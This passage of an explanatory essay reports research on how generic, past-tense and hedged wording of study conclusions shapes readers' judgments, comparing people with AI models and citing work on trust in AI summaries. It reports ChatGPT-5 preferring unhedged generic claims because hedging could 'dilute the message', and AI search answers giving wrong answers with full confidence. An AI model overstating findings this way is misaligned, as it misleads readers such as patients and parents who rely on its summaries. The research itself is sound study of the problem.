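The half-point gap between biomedical researchers and laypeople is modest, but it could matter when researchers write for the public. Suppose a drug helps 60 of every 100 adolescents who take it. A researcher writes "the drug helps adolescents", meaning that it helps more often than not, and a colleague understands it that way. A parent who takes the sentence to mean nearly all adolescents will expect too much of it. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that students read generic sentences like this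 one as covering almost all members of a category.

Whether a summary that says "the drug helps adolescents" is faithful to the trial report depends on what readers take the sentence to mean. An expert who reads it narrowly might approve a summary that misleads the patients it was written for, while one who codes every generic statement as an overgeneralisation might reject a sentence that other experts would understand correctly.

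Weighting the published coefficients by group size suggests that, when a conclusion moved from the generic to the past tense, laypeople lowered their rating of how widely it applied by about a quarter of a point and psychologists by about three quarters. The two models hardly changed theirs. A model that rates "improved" and "improves" as equally broad may be less likely to preserve the difference in a summary. This is only a possible explanation for the changes of tense that Peters and Chin-Yee counted, because the models here were rating sentences, not summarising.

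Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and one of its explanations was that hedging could "dilute the message". DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" in 56% of cases, so not all models chose the generic most often.

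Most of the laypeople had an undergraduate degree, so they were probably better educated than the general public. A high rating for how widely a conclusion applies is also not necessarily a mistake, because some participants may have rated how much the sentence claimed, whether or not they believed it.

### What stronger wording does to readers

Because the survey varied the wording at random, it also tests whether stronger claims change what readers think. The next table compares the other two versions with the generic one. The averages include ratings from both people and models.

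| Change from the generic version | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedge | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Generic wording made conclusions seem to apply more widely, but it hardly changed what participants expected to do with them. The differences in impact were less than a tenth of a point and concerned intentions, not actions. The past tense narrowed the claim without making it less credible. Hedges did make claims less credible, perhaps because "might" seemed uninformative. One participant objected that such a conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

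Earlier research is mixed. The paper cites a study of laypeople by Clelland and Haigh (2025) that found no difference between generics and the past tense in how widely a result seemed to apply. In a study by DeJesus and colleagues (2019), students often judged generics introduced by "shows" or "demonstrates" at least as conclusive as bare ones, and tended to judge those with "suggests" or "might" less conclusive. This supports treating a change from "suggests" to "shows" as a change in meaning, although the students only rated sentences and did not have to act on them.

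Other experiments measure how people respond to AI answers without varying how confident the answers sound. Xu and colleagues cite two such experiments. In a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. In an experiment with mock search pages, AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies. Neither experiment shows how omitting a hedge such as "may" affects readers. A direct test would give one group a summary with the source's hedge and another group the same summary without it, then compare their decisions.

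Readers can usually recover a lost qualifier only by opening the source, so the drop in clicks matters. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Many readers also see little reason to check. In a BBC survey published alongside the 2025 audit, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

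An answer's tone gives readers little help in deciding whether to check it. From May to July 2026, testers for Common Sense Media's *Google Search* used accounts set up as children's. Google's AI features gave correct and incorrect answers with similar confidence, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Readers who check an answer may still have to work hard to find a limit it left out. Journalists in the EBU and BBC audit reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.
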